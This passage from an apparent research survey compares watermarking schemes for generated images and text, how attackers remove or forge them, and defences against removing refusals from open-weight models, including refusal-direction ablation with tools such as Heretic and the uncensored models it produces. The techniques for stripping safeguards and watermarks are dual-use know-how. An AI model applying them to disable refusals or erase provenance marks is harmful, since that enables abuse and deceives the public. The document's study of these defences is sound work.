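An unmarked picture should match 24 of the 48 bits on average. With a threshold of 41 matches, the false alarm rate is about 3 in 10 million. This is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate below one in a million, since a threshold of 40 would raise it to 1.7 in a million. After a combination of cropping, brightening and compression, the extractor still reads 92% of the bits correctly, or about 44, so the test flags a typical picture. An attacker can defeat the test without erasing the whole signature. If an attack reduced the accuracy to 80%, the average would be about 38 matches, and the test would miss most pictures.

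The calculation is only as accurate as the coin-toss assumption. Fernandez and colleagues found that their extractor's raw outputs were biased and correlated on ordinary pictures, and they corrected this before using the formula. Gowal and colleagues avoid the assumption by setting their thresholds from large collections of real examples.

A developer can also place the mark before generation begins. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) change how a diffusion model chooses its starting noise. Normally each number in the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. Gunn and colleagues keep the random sizes but take the signs from a pseudorandom code, a set of sequences that look random to anyone without the secret key. If the random draw is (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and the code gives (−1, +1, +1), the starting noise is (−0.3, 1.2, 0.8). For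 Stable Diffusion 2.1, the noise contains 16,384 numbers. The detector runs the generation process approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then uses the key to check whether the signs fit the code. The code tolerates errors, so the check can succeed even when many of the estimated signs are wrong.

Gunn and colleagues prove that if the code is pseudorandom, nobody with realistic computing power can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key, even after many requests to the generator. They also trained a classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It memorised its training examples but did no better than guessing on new pictures, whereas the same classifier learned to recognise every other watermark they tried. They warn against relying on this version where secrecy is critical, because their experimental settings don't meet the proof's requirements.

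Text watermarks usually work by influencing which tokens the model chooses. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) explain the common scheme, known as KGW, in *OpenStamp*. Before each new token, the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary as a "green list", then slightly raises the scores of those tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. If each list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 80 is 4.9 standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance.

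Whoever runs a downloaded model can skip this step too, so researchers have tried to build the preference into the weights. One way is to train a model to imitate the output of a watermarked one. Bakshi and colleagues instead change the unembedding layer, the final matrix U that turns the model's last vector h into a score for each token. With an added matrix ΔW, the scores become

(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

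and the extra term favours some tokens over others, depending on the context. The detector compares how probable the text is under the watermarked model and under the original.

### Knowing the generator, the detector or the location

An attacker could know how the generator works, how the detector works, or where the watermark is in the image or the model. Interpretability research mainly provides the last of these. So far, having a copy of the right part of the generator or detector has helped attackers more.

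Fernandez and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether knowing the generator helps. They passed watermarked pictures through autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it. Most autoencoders could bring the extractor's accuracy close to chance only by considerably damaging the picture, with a similarity score (PSNR, where higher is better) below 26 decibels. Using the same autoencoder as the generator removed the watermark and kept the score above 29. They explain that this autoencoder changes the picture in exactly the range where the watermark lies.

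The attacker in this experiment benefits from the signal's location without having to find it, and needs only the right component. Fernandez and colleagues call access to that component a strong assumption, because a developer doesn't have to distribute the original generator. But open-source generators also use the autoencoder from their experiments, so anybody can download it. A developer who keeps the model private could train a new autoencoder and not release it, but one who releases the whole model doesn't have that option.

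Access to the extractor helps an attacker even more. The attacker can compute which small changes will scramble the bits, and so remove the watermark with less damage to the picture. They could also forge a watermark by putting another user's signature on an ordinary photograph, so that it looks as if that user generated it. Fernandez and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the extractor private.

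Gowal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from running a large system. If a company publishes its encoder or decoder, removing the watermark becomes particularly easy, and attackers can practise on the published version before trying a related private one. Anyone with the encoder can also produce pairs of pictures from before and after marking, which help attackers. Google mainly aims to make attacks too expensive for people without access, which is easier than withstanding a determined attacker who has the models. Google can improve the decoder at any time but can't change the marks on pictures already in circulation, so an old encoder remains a problem.

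This secrecy does not extend to the general method. Cao and colleagues describe watermark design as loosely following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Gunn and colleagues published their method and code on this basis. Learned detectors such as Google's fit the principle less well, because the network has to stay secret as well as any key.

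In *SpreadMark*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) test several kinds of attack on the same watermarks, so the attacks can be compared. They tested their own scheme and nine others, all of which mark finished pictures. The table gives the share of marked photographs that the detector still recognised for SpreadMark and five of the others, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Scheme | No attack | Attack on general image features | Rewriting by another generator | Attack using the detector |
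|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| StegaStamp | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| TrustMark | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RivaGAN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| WAM | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SpreadMark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The attack on image features comes closest to interpretability. It simplifies a separate network's representation of the picture, in the hope of losing the watermark along with other details, but the attacker does not have to work out which features carry the mark. On these photographs, it weakened each of the ten schemes less than plain rewriting did. Attackers with full access to the detector reduced recognition to 2% or less for all nine schemes that Song and colleagues tested this way. Some attacks could change the picture more than others, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives no reason to think that studying image features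 removes watermarks better than running the picture through an ordinary generator.

### Small regions and whole pictures

Song and colleagues also measured where each scheme puts its bits. They flipped one bit of the hidden message, compared the two versions of the marked picture, and calculated the bit's footprint:

footprint = (Σ Δⱼ²)² / (d · Σ Δⱼ⁴)

Δⱼ is the change in the picture's j-th value, and d is the number of values. If a bit changes 4 values out of 100 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the footprint is 4² / (100 × 4) = 0.04. If it changes all 100 equally, the footprint is 1. All nine earlier schemes had small footprints. Their encoders were trained only to make the message invisible and readable, with no penalty for packing a bit into a small part of the picture.

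This finding might help an attacker, who could concentrate on the regions that matter. Song and colleagues didn't test such an attack. The measurement also requires the encoder, because it involves marking the same picture with two different messages. Anyone who can do that already has the matched examples that Gowal and colleagues worry about.

SpreadMark gives each bit a secret random pattern that covers the whole picture. The encoder adds the pattern for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0, and the decoder checks whether the added or the subtracted pattern fits the picture better. The idea comes from radio engineering. In theory, an attacker who doesn't know the patterns has to disturb much more of the picture to flip a bit.

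After rewriting by another generator, SpreadMark's detection rate was 0.77, the highest of the ten schemes on this set of photographs. On a second set it was 0.60, slightly below StegaStamp's 0.66, although StegaStamp changes the picture more visibly. When Song and colleagues increased the picture size from 128 to 256 pixels per side, detection after rewriting fell almost to zero. SpreadMark has a different decoder and training procedure from the other schemes, so they present the link between footprint and fragility as a correlation. They also note that every marked picture contains all the secret patterns, which never change, so someone with enough pictures might be able to estimate them.

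Gunn and colleagues' watermark spreads its signal too, over the signs of the entire starting noise. The paper states this location, but knowing it helps an attacker very little without the key. In tests of ten kinds of attack, none brought the detection rate below 99% without a marked loss of image quality. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the rate to 94% but left the pictures visibly blurred.

An older scheme, Tree-Ring, also marks the starting noise, but with a fixed pattern of rings. Gunn and colleagues removed this mark with little effect on the pictures, because a neural network easily learns the pattern from examples. Since both marks are in the same place, the difference between them is whether an outsider can learn the pattern.

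### Watermarks in the weights

Localization seems most likely to help with in-weights watermarks, because the owner of a downloaded model has full access to it. For Stable Signature, however, ordinary fine-tuning seems to be enough. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the watermark by retraining, the images deteriorated, but *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a different form of fine-tuning removed it from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and preserved visual quality.

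In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well in-weights text watermarks in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model survive changes that users routinely make to downloaded models, whether or not they want to remove the watermark. These changes include quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and pruning, which sets some of them to zero. The table gives the share of generated texts in which the detector found the watermark. The false alarm rate is 5%, so a score near 0.05 means the watermark is effectively gone.

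| Watermark | Unaltered | 4-bit quantization | Half the weights pruned | 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, learned by imitation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| KTH, learned by imitation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GaussMark | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Unremovable | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.24 | 0.67 |
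| KGW, confined to selected weights | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

Quantization and pruning hardly affect a watermark, presumably because both are meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on general text does much more damage, and it doesn't require knowing where the watermark is. Many people fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, so they can also remove a watermark without meaning to.

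In the last row of the table, defenders try to use localization. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked a model, fine-tuned it until the watermark was gone, and compared the weights to find which ones had contributed most to its removal. They then watermarked a fresh copy without relying on those weights. The new watermark survived fine-tuning on mathematics somewhat better than the ordinary version, and it did slightly better when they blended the model's weights with those of the unmarked original. But this didn't solve the main problem, since after fine-tuning on web text the new version scored 0.34 and the ordinary version 0.35.

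Training on more watermarked text did more to help the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with a GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the watermarked training text from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector recognised 97% of the model's texts, compared with 87% when the model had been trained on the smaller amount. After 2,500 steps, the 97% figure had fallen to 84%.

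OpenStamp is a good test of whether knowing a watermark's location is enough to remove it, because Bakshi and colleagues say exactly which layer holds the watermark. They replaced that layer with a new one and trained it while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 15.1 for the watermarked model. With the new layer, it was still 351.7 after training on 800 million tokens, far too high for usable text. The original layer also contains something the model needs in order to work. Fine-tuning the model did weaken OpenStamp, though more slowly than it weakened the other methods.

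The attacker would do better with the original layer, since subtracting it from the published one gives exactly the added matrix ΔW. The developer therefore has to keep the original secret, and the method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. But someone who has the unmarked model doesn't need to remove the watermark from the published one, just as someone with the original Stable Diffusion doesn't need to recover an erased concept.

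The watermark called Unremovable is the exception. It adds a component that popular language models don't normally have, so anyone can locate the watermark by looking at the model's list of components. Gloaguen and colleagues consider it easy to remove for that reason. Knowing the location is decisive here, but finding it requires no interpretability research.

Later work has reduced one of these weaknesses without locating the watermark inside the model. Users often merge models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated a merge at every training step so that the model learned a watermark that would survive one. For one common type of merge, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. But fine-tuning the watermarked models on German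 or mathematics still reduced detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15 and 25%. On other subjects, detection fell to between 28 and 40%.

### A watermark made from a concept direction

If concept directions carry meaning, they might also make good watermarks. A paraphrase replaces many of the words, which weakens a watermark that depends on individual tokens, but it mostly preserves the meaning. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, tested whether a text written under the influence of a secret concept direction would keep a recognisable trace after someone reworded it. While the model writes, the method changes each activation h at one layer to

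h + α‖h‖v

where v is the direction, α sets the strength and ‖h‖ is the length of h. To detect the mark, Pletenev fed the finished text back into the unchanged model and trained a probe on its activations to tell steered texts from normal ones. The directions stood for formality, sentiment and complexity, and a random direction served as a control.

The mark was weak as long as the text stayed fluent. On a small Llama 3.2 model, after sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing, the probe scored 0.65 for the best direction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary KGW watermark scored 0.81. A stronger paraphrasing program reduced the scores to 0.59 and 0.65, and on a small Qwen model it left both methods close to 0.5.

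The random direction worked about as well as the meaningful ones. At a higher strength, it scored 0.86 on Llama, above formality (0.70) and complexity (0.59) but below sentiment. On Qwen it scored 0.97, above all three. The signal was nearly equally strong at every layer Pletenev probed and never peaked at the steered layer. Apparently the probe detected that something had pushed the text away from the model's normal writing, and the text was easy to recognise only when the push had damaged it.

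A secret random direction could serve as a key, so the detectability of random directions isn't a flaw in itself. But formality and sentiment were chosen because their meaning was expected to survive a paraphrase, and the experiment gives little support for that. An attacker also has nothing to locate, since the trace is a general disturbance of the text. Pletenev tested only models with up to about 2 billion parameters and steered one layer in each. Pletenev doesn't claim that the negative result extends to SLAM, another project, which builds a watermark from sparse autoencoder features for grammatical structure, such as tense and voice.

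### The argument that any watermark can fail

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under two assumptions, no watermark can be strong. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a certain amount of rewording.

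One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed output answers the prompt as well as the original. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a long series of them can reach a wide range of other good outputs. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked material by mistake, so most good outputs don't carry the mark. The attacker can therefore expect to reach an unmarked output as good as the original.

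The theorem holds even if the detector and its key are secret, the attacker doesn't know which watermark the developer used, and the attacker's model is much weaker than the one that produced the output. The proof doesn't rely on interpretability. Interpretability might make removal easier or less damaging, as the shared autoencoder did in Fernandez and colleagues' experiment, but removal is possible without it where the two assumptions hold.

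Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Before the attack, the average detection scores were between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level for ordinary text. Afterwards they were between 0.7 and 1.6, all below the usual threshold of 1.645. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones. Those comparisons cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often an attacker would have to accept a worse text. Zhang and colleagues report that the same approach removed Stable Signature's watermark from pictures.

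The assumptions are easier to accept for some purposes than for others, because an attack that preserves quality may still change the content. A student who wants an essay without a watermark may accept any essay that would get the same grade. Someone who wants to pass off a particular fake photograph as real needs the same people in the same scene. The definition of quality can include such requirements, but then fewer good alternatives exist, and it becomes harder to move among them by small changes. In the extreme case where a question has only one acceptable answer, that answer cannot carry a watermark.

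The theorem covers watermarks with secret keys, including Gunn and colleagues' watermark, wherever its assumptions hold. None of the ten kinds of attack they tested removed the watermark without harming the picture, but this shows only that the attacks available in 2024 were not good enough. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since better models can also be used to assess quality more accurately.

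A weak watermark can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues mention using one to keep generated text out of training data and to make misinformation or cheating less convenient. If a provider has a duty to mark content as robustly as is technically feasible, a watermark that most people never try to remove could meet it, though it would offer little protection against the few who do try.

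## What defenders have built from the same methods

Before releasing a model, a developer can run the same searches as an attacker and remove or disguise what they find. Researchers have tried this with erased concepts in image generators and with refusals in language models. The defence must withstand adaptive attacks and, in an open-weight model, fine-tuning. Most of the researchers tested at least a simple adaptive attack but not fine-tuning.

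### Projecting the remnant out of an erased model

SubDefense is the counterpart of SubAttack, the attack that finds readable embeddings for an erased concept. Chen and colleagues run SubAttack on the erased model many times, collect the directions it finds as the columns of a matrix V, and change every token embedding v in the vocabulary to

v_new = v − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀv

This is the joint projection from the worked example, but with embeddings of 768 numbers instead of two. The defender needs the erased model's weights and some pictures of the concept. In a timing test, each direction took about eight minutes to learn on one graphics card, so the 100 directions that Chen and colleagues usually remove would take more than 13 hours. After that, generating a picture takes no longer than before.

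The table shows the results when the researchers removed 100 directions from an ESD model with nudity erased and reran the attacks. They learned new attack embeddings on the defended model, so the attacks are adaptive.

| Attack | Success before SubDefense | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 18.11% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompt optimised for each picture | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| SubAttack | 97.56% | 42.33% |
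| Concept Inversion | 85.11% | 75.67% |

SubAttack and the adversarial prompts have to build on the vocabulary's embeddings, which SubDefense has edited. Concept Inversion can use any list of 768 numbers, and SubDefense weakened it very little. Even that small effect required an extra step, in which Chen and colleagues projected the attacker's finished embedding before the model used it. A company could apply this step on its own servers, but someone running the model at home could skip it. They could also restore the original token embeddings, because ESD does not change the text encoder and Stable Diffusion's encoder is public.

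Removing more directions eventually stops most Concept Inversion attacks. Their success rate fell to 18.11% after 350 directions were removed and 8.89% after 390, which is just over half of the embedding space. But the pictures also followed harmless prompts less closely. A standard score for the match between picture and prompt fell from 30.13 with no directions removed to 29.58 with 100 and 24.72 with 350. Chen and colleagues therefore remove only 100 in most of their tests.

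Results for individual painters suggest that side effects can begin earlier. Removing 20 directions from a model that had lost Van Gogh's style lowered the match score by 0.80 for Van Gogh prompts, 0.49 for Monet and 0.44 for Picasso, but raised it by 0.42 for Cézanne. Scores for prompts about paintings in general hardly changed.

The attacks may still work partly because no single search finds every direction. When Chen and colleagues repeated their search with different pictures, the two sets of 100 directions overlapped by 0.31, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones would score 0.13. So what remains has some stable structure, but a new search also finds new directions. They also mention that some of what remains may not be linear, in which case no projection of this kind would remove it.

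SubDefense looks most useful as an addition to other defences. SubAttack succeeded 21.67% of the time against the adversarially trained STEREO, and SubDefense reduced this to 6.67% by projecting out 20 directions. The interpretable search evidently found something that STEREO's training had missed, although Chen and colleagues report only the SubAttack result for this combination.

In an exploratory test with Ring-A-Bell, an attack that needs only black-box access, SubDefense lowered the attack's success rate on the ESD model from 57.89% to 4.21%. This defense would help a website where users can only type prompts. None of the experiments involve fine-tuning.

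### SAE features as a guide to erasure

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might allow a more precise edit than projection, which also removes anything else that lies along the same direction. SAeUron, which Cywiński and Deja introduced in 2025, applies an SAE to the denoiser's activations after cross-attention. It finds the features that respond to an unwanted concept and suppresses them during image generation.

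However, a concept doesn't always have its own feature. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) write in *SAEmnesia* that SAeUron may spread one concept over several features, so the developer has to search for the right combination to suppress. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) also notes the opposite problem, that one feature can mix several concepts.

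Cassano and colleagues solve this by labelling the concepts while they train the SAE. A term in the training objective rewards one chosen feature for responding whenever its concept is present. To erase the concept, they wait until that feature's activation z rises above its usual average, then replace it with

z_new = γμz

where μ is the feature's average activation on examples of the concept and γ is a negative number. On a benchmark of objects and styles, they report a 9.22% improvement over SAeUron at erasing objects. They also cut the search for good settings by 96.67%, because each concept has only one feature to adjust.

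Cassano and colleagues point out that detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly, because the image generator's weights never change. A company can therefore easily reverse an erasure, but so can anyone who downloads the model.

Running an SAE alongside the generator also takes time. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, found that SAeUron made generation 73.3% slower on SDXL-Turbo, a model built for speed. At their assumed graphics card price of $4 an hour, that comes to roughly $560 per million pictures.

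A more basic problem is that a feature that detects a concept well can still work badly for changing it. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Cassano and others in which SAE features detected concepts, but steering with them could push activations outside the model's normal range and leave visible flaws in the picture. Xiahou and colleagues make the same criticism of SAeUron. The problem is also consistent with Shi and colleagues' own result when they used SAE features to restore an erased concept and got cat fur without cats.

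Two methods from 2026 therefore use the features only to decide what to change, and then change the weights by training. In Concept Acupuncturist, Xiahou and colleagues pick the one cross-attention block most closely tied to the concept. They record the block's output with the concept's features turned down, then train the block to produce that output without the SAE. On SDXL-Turbo, the method's success rate at erasing four concepts was on average 36 percentage points higher than the best rival's. Training one block this way took 46.4% less computation than the usual approach, which runs the whole generation process.

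Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, use a similar idea. They give each feature a score, its average activation multiplied by the share of generation steps at which it is among the strongest. They keep features that score high on prompts with the concept and low on matched prompts without it. Then they train the generator to minimise

mean of z_f² over the concept's features + λ · mean of (z_f − z_f⁰)² over all the others

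where z_f is a feature's activation in the model being trained and z_f⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The first term silences the concept, and the second penalises changes to everything else.

Switching off the selected features changes the picture, but the effect is not limited to the intended attribute. Switching off three features associated with breasts reduced detections of exposed breasts from 283 to 7, but also reduced detections of exposed armpits from 115 to 38 and of bellies from 132 to 52. This is harmless when the aim is to remove nudity in general, but it would matter to someone trying to remove one attribute and keep related ones.

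### What adversarial training achieves without localization

Jiang and colleagues compared PEAK with methods that don't use SAEs, including two that rely on adversarial training, STEREO and AdvUnlearn. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvUnlearn in two steps. The developer first searches for a prompt that makes the edited model estimate the same noise that the original model estimated for the forbidden concept, then trains the edited model to erase that prompt too. The search uses gradients and doesn't require knowing where the model represents anything.

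The table gives results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detections come from one picture for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Higher scores in the last column mean that pictures match harmless prompts better.

| Erased with | Exposed body parts detected | Success of black-box adversarial prompts (MMA) | Success of white-box adversarial prompts | Match with harmless prompts |
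|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 582 | 96.50% | 98.31% | 26.63 |
| ESD | 70 | 6.70% | 83.05% | 25.64 |
| UCE | 138 | 24.20% | 86.44% | 26.32 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21 | 0.30% | 16.95% | 23.96 |
| STEREO | 6 | 1.10% | 15.25% | 25.16 |
| PEAK | 6 | 0.80% | 16.10% | 26.46 |

PEAK resists the white-box attack about as well as the two adversarially trained models and much better than ESD or UCE. Localization seems to add precision. PEAK's pictures follow harmless prompts nearly as well as the original model's, while AdvUnlearn's robustness comes with a considerable loss of quality. This precision benefits ordinary users and remains even if someone invents a better attack. PEAK did less well on art, as one might expect from the recovery experiments. A classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 13.67% of the pictures generated from prompts for that style.

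Comparisons like this depend a lot on who runs them. Li and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn against the same type of white-box attack, and the attack succeeded 64.79% of the time, almost four times the figure in the table. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few points between two defences means very little when the figures come from different papers.

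Li and colleagues also improved adversarial training without locating any features. They noticed that erasing the word "nudity" changed the model's response to "naked" much more than its response to "sexual" or "erotic". Their method, AEGIS, therefore learns an artificial embedding closer to the centre of the whole group of related words and trains the model away from it. Adding this target lowered the attack's success rate from 76.05% to 26.06% for ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn.

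Jiang and colleagues call their erasure "persistent", but they support this only with attacks that work through the prompt. They don't try learned embeddings, which were the hardest attacks for SubDefense to stop, or fine-tuning, which brought objects back to ESD and UCE models in a few minutes. PEAK changes the weights more selectively than those methods, and it isn't obvious whether that would make retraining harder or easier. Xiahou and colleagues consider attackers who download the model, but only ones who remove add-ons or query it unchanged. They regard later changes to the weights as outside the provider's responsibility. That may be a fair position on liability, but it leaves the main threat to an open-weight model untested.

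### Making the refusal direction harder to use

Three defences from 2026 try to spoil the mean difference from which attackers compute a refusal direction.

**INSEP** is the defence in which Brugere and colleagues make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. It measures how far apart the two groups are with

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. If training brings the harmful average down to 1.5, d falls to 0.125 and the direction says very little about which prompts are harmful.

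At each step, the program picks the prompts that are easiest to tell apart, recomputes the direction from them and trains the model to reduce d. On its own, this could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so other terms in the objective train the model to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Another term trains it to resist prefilling.

Brugere and colleagues ran seven defences against five attacks on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first three result columns show how harmful the answers were after each attack, from 0 to 1. ART is a rival method that trains a model to keep refusing after someone removes the direction.

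| Defence | Direction removed | Heretic | Prefilling | Share of answers that were coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

INSEP greatly weakened both kinds of weight edit and left the model's score on a general knowledge test unchanged. Across eight models, a combined score for safety, answer quality and retained knowledge averaged 0.80 with INSEP, 0.56 with the next best defence and 0.47 with no defence.

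These attackers adapted to some extent by computing new directions from the defended model and choosing the layer that worked best. But Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a better direction in the defended model. They say that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder but doesn't rule out every attack. They treat fine-tuning as a separate threat.

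**Refusal aliases** replace the refusal signal with a private code. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write into the residual stream:

W_new = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

The rows of R are the directions that carry the refusal signal, and the rows of A are small random vectors. RW gives how much of the signal the layer would write. The edit replaces that part with the same amount of the random vectors. Truong then corrects the later layers that read from the stream so that they respond to the random vectors as they did to the refusal signal. Neither step needs further training.

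Truong re-extracted the refusal direction from the defended models, removed it, and scored how strongly they still tended to refuse. For Llama 3 8B, the score after the attack was 7.85 with aliases and 5.69 without. For Gemma 2 9B, it was −1.31 with aliases and −16.01 without, so the attack still partly worked. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell only from 70.2% to 68.8%.

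Brugere and colleagues tested aliases independently and found worse results. On Qwen, aliases appeared to stop every attack, but nearly half of the answers were incoherent, and a model can score well on safety by writing gibberish. On the combined score, aliases averaged 0.38 over seven models, lower than with no defence. Brugere and colleagues used the method's default settings, while Truong searched for the best ones for each model, so a developer who tunes the settings might get better results. Truong didn't test fine-tuning or attackers who know about the aliases and look for them.

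**Decoy directions** leave the refusal signal where it is and add a louder one next to it. Muhamed and colleagues take over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. If a is a prompt's score along the refusal direction, each of these neurons adds approximately

s · β · a² · u

to the residual stream when a is large and positive, where s and β are constants and u is a direction at right angles to refusal. The square makes the decoy far stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. It therefore dominates the difference between their averages. If the real refusal signal contributes 3 units to that difference and the decoy 30, the direction an attacker computes has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the real one.

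The decoys have to be chosen carefully, because random ones still let the attack succeed 72.3% of the time. With optimised decoys, direction removal on Llama 3 8B succeeded in 1.8% of cases, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model. Heretic's success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single graphics card, while the trained defences in the comparison take between one and fifteen hours. With the decoys, the model still answered 91.6% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 20.8% for a model trained with LAT, one of those alternatives.

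Muhamed and colleagues tested adaptive attacks more thoroughly than the other two teams. Their attacker removed a direction, computed a new one from what remained, and repeated this up to eight times, keeping all earlier directions removed. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 65% of the time against decoys, 58% against the best trained defence and 75% against another trained defence, Circuit Breakers. After eight rounds, the defended model scored 5.82 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.89 for the untouched original, so the attacker also ends up with a worse model. In a different test, the attacker tried to find the altered neurons and switch them off, but recovered only part of the lost compliance.

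This defence also assumes that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model, but it may help a little against attacks that use only prompts. Automatically generated suffixes made the undefended model comply 27.7% of the time and the defended one 1.7%. Against an attack in which another model keeps rephrasing the request, the compliance rate fell only from 55.1% to 37.5%. A company could get this benefit on a hosted model, where attackers can't remove directions anyway.

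Aliases and decoys are both useless if the attacker has the model from before the edit. Truong says so and recommends the method only to developers who have not yet released any weights. Muhamed and colleagues exclude such an attacker from their tests. INSEP has the same weakness in practice, since anyone with the undefended version can strip that version instead.

### Filtering the training data

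The best evidence of resistance to fine-tuning comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose method involves no interpretability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text they had removed. By comparison, a few hundred steps were enough to restore image generators' ability to produce erased objects.

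A plausible reason for the difference is that refusal training and concept erasure mostly change when a model uses an ability rather than remove the ability. A short period of retraining can undo that change, whereas a model that never learned the material has to be taught it.

A developer who filters training data must choose what to leave out before the most expensive part of training begins, so an oversight is expensive to correct. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The result for biology may also not carry over to pictures, because technical knowledge takes a lot of text to teach, while DreamBooth can teach a model a new subject with only a few pictures. Filtering also can't replace refusals for requests that draw on ordinary knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

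### Are the gains lasting?

The gains from localization are probably temporary against an attacker who has the weights. When tests let attackers start again on the defended model, much of the protection often disappeared, as with SubDefense against Concept Inversion and decoys against repeated direction removal. Fine-tuning is likely to weaken these defences even more. Nobody has measured its effect on them, but it undid the safety training of other models that had resisted the search for a refusal direction.

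The defences still have some value. Many people who want an uncensored model will run a popular tool such as Heretic and give up if it fails, and INSEP and decoys both make Heretic much less effective. How long this lasts depends on how quickly somebody updates the tool. Brugere and colleagues themselves expect future attacks that use nonlinear methods to find refusal.

The gains are more secure where attackers can't reach the weights. The provider of a hosted image generator can use SubDefense without customers restoring the old embeddings, and it can keep an SAE attached indefinitely. PEAK's improved precision helps everyone who uses an erased model for legitimate work. These benefits don't depend on outdoing attackers, and interpretability seems to have contributed to them directly.

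In a survey on whether understanding models makes them safer, Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. The evidence on safeguards supports their caution. Adversarial training can match feature-guided erasure for robustness, and data filtering has held up under a test that hasn't been applied to the others.

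None of the papers on these defences describes a commercial or widely used model with one built in. Jiang and colleagues have published their erased models, but their main results are for a version of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Brugere and colleagues, at JPMorgan Chase, have released no defended models. These teams also haven't shown that the refusal defences work on the largest open-weight models, since INSEP's tests only cover models with up to 14 billion parameters. By contrast, developers such as the Qwen Team already use data filtering when making their products.

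## How safeguards are removed in practice

People who design defences against direction removal assume that attackers will use it on open-weight language models. Since late 2025 that has been fairly accurate, at least for the modified models that people share. With image generators, however, people who want sexual pictures of someone they know, or of a celebrity, mostly fine-tune an ordinary open-weight model, which doesn't require knowing where the model represents anything.

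### Altered language models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the fullest count of language models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. The company searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers.

People published an average of about 89 originals a month for the first 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The increase coincided with the arrival of Heretic, the free program that automates direction removal. 10a Labs found no Heretic models from October 2025 but 132 from November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. In early 2026 the share was 54%.

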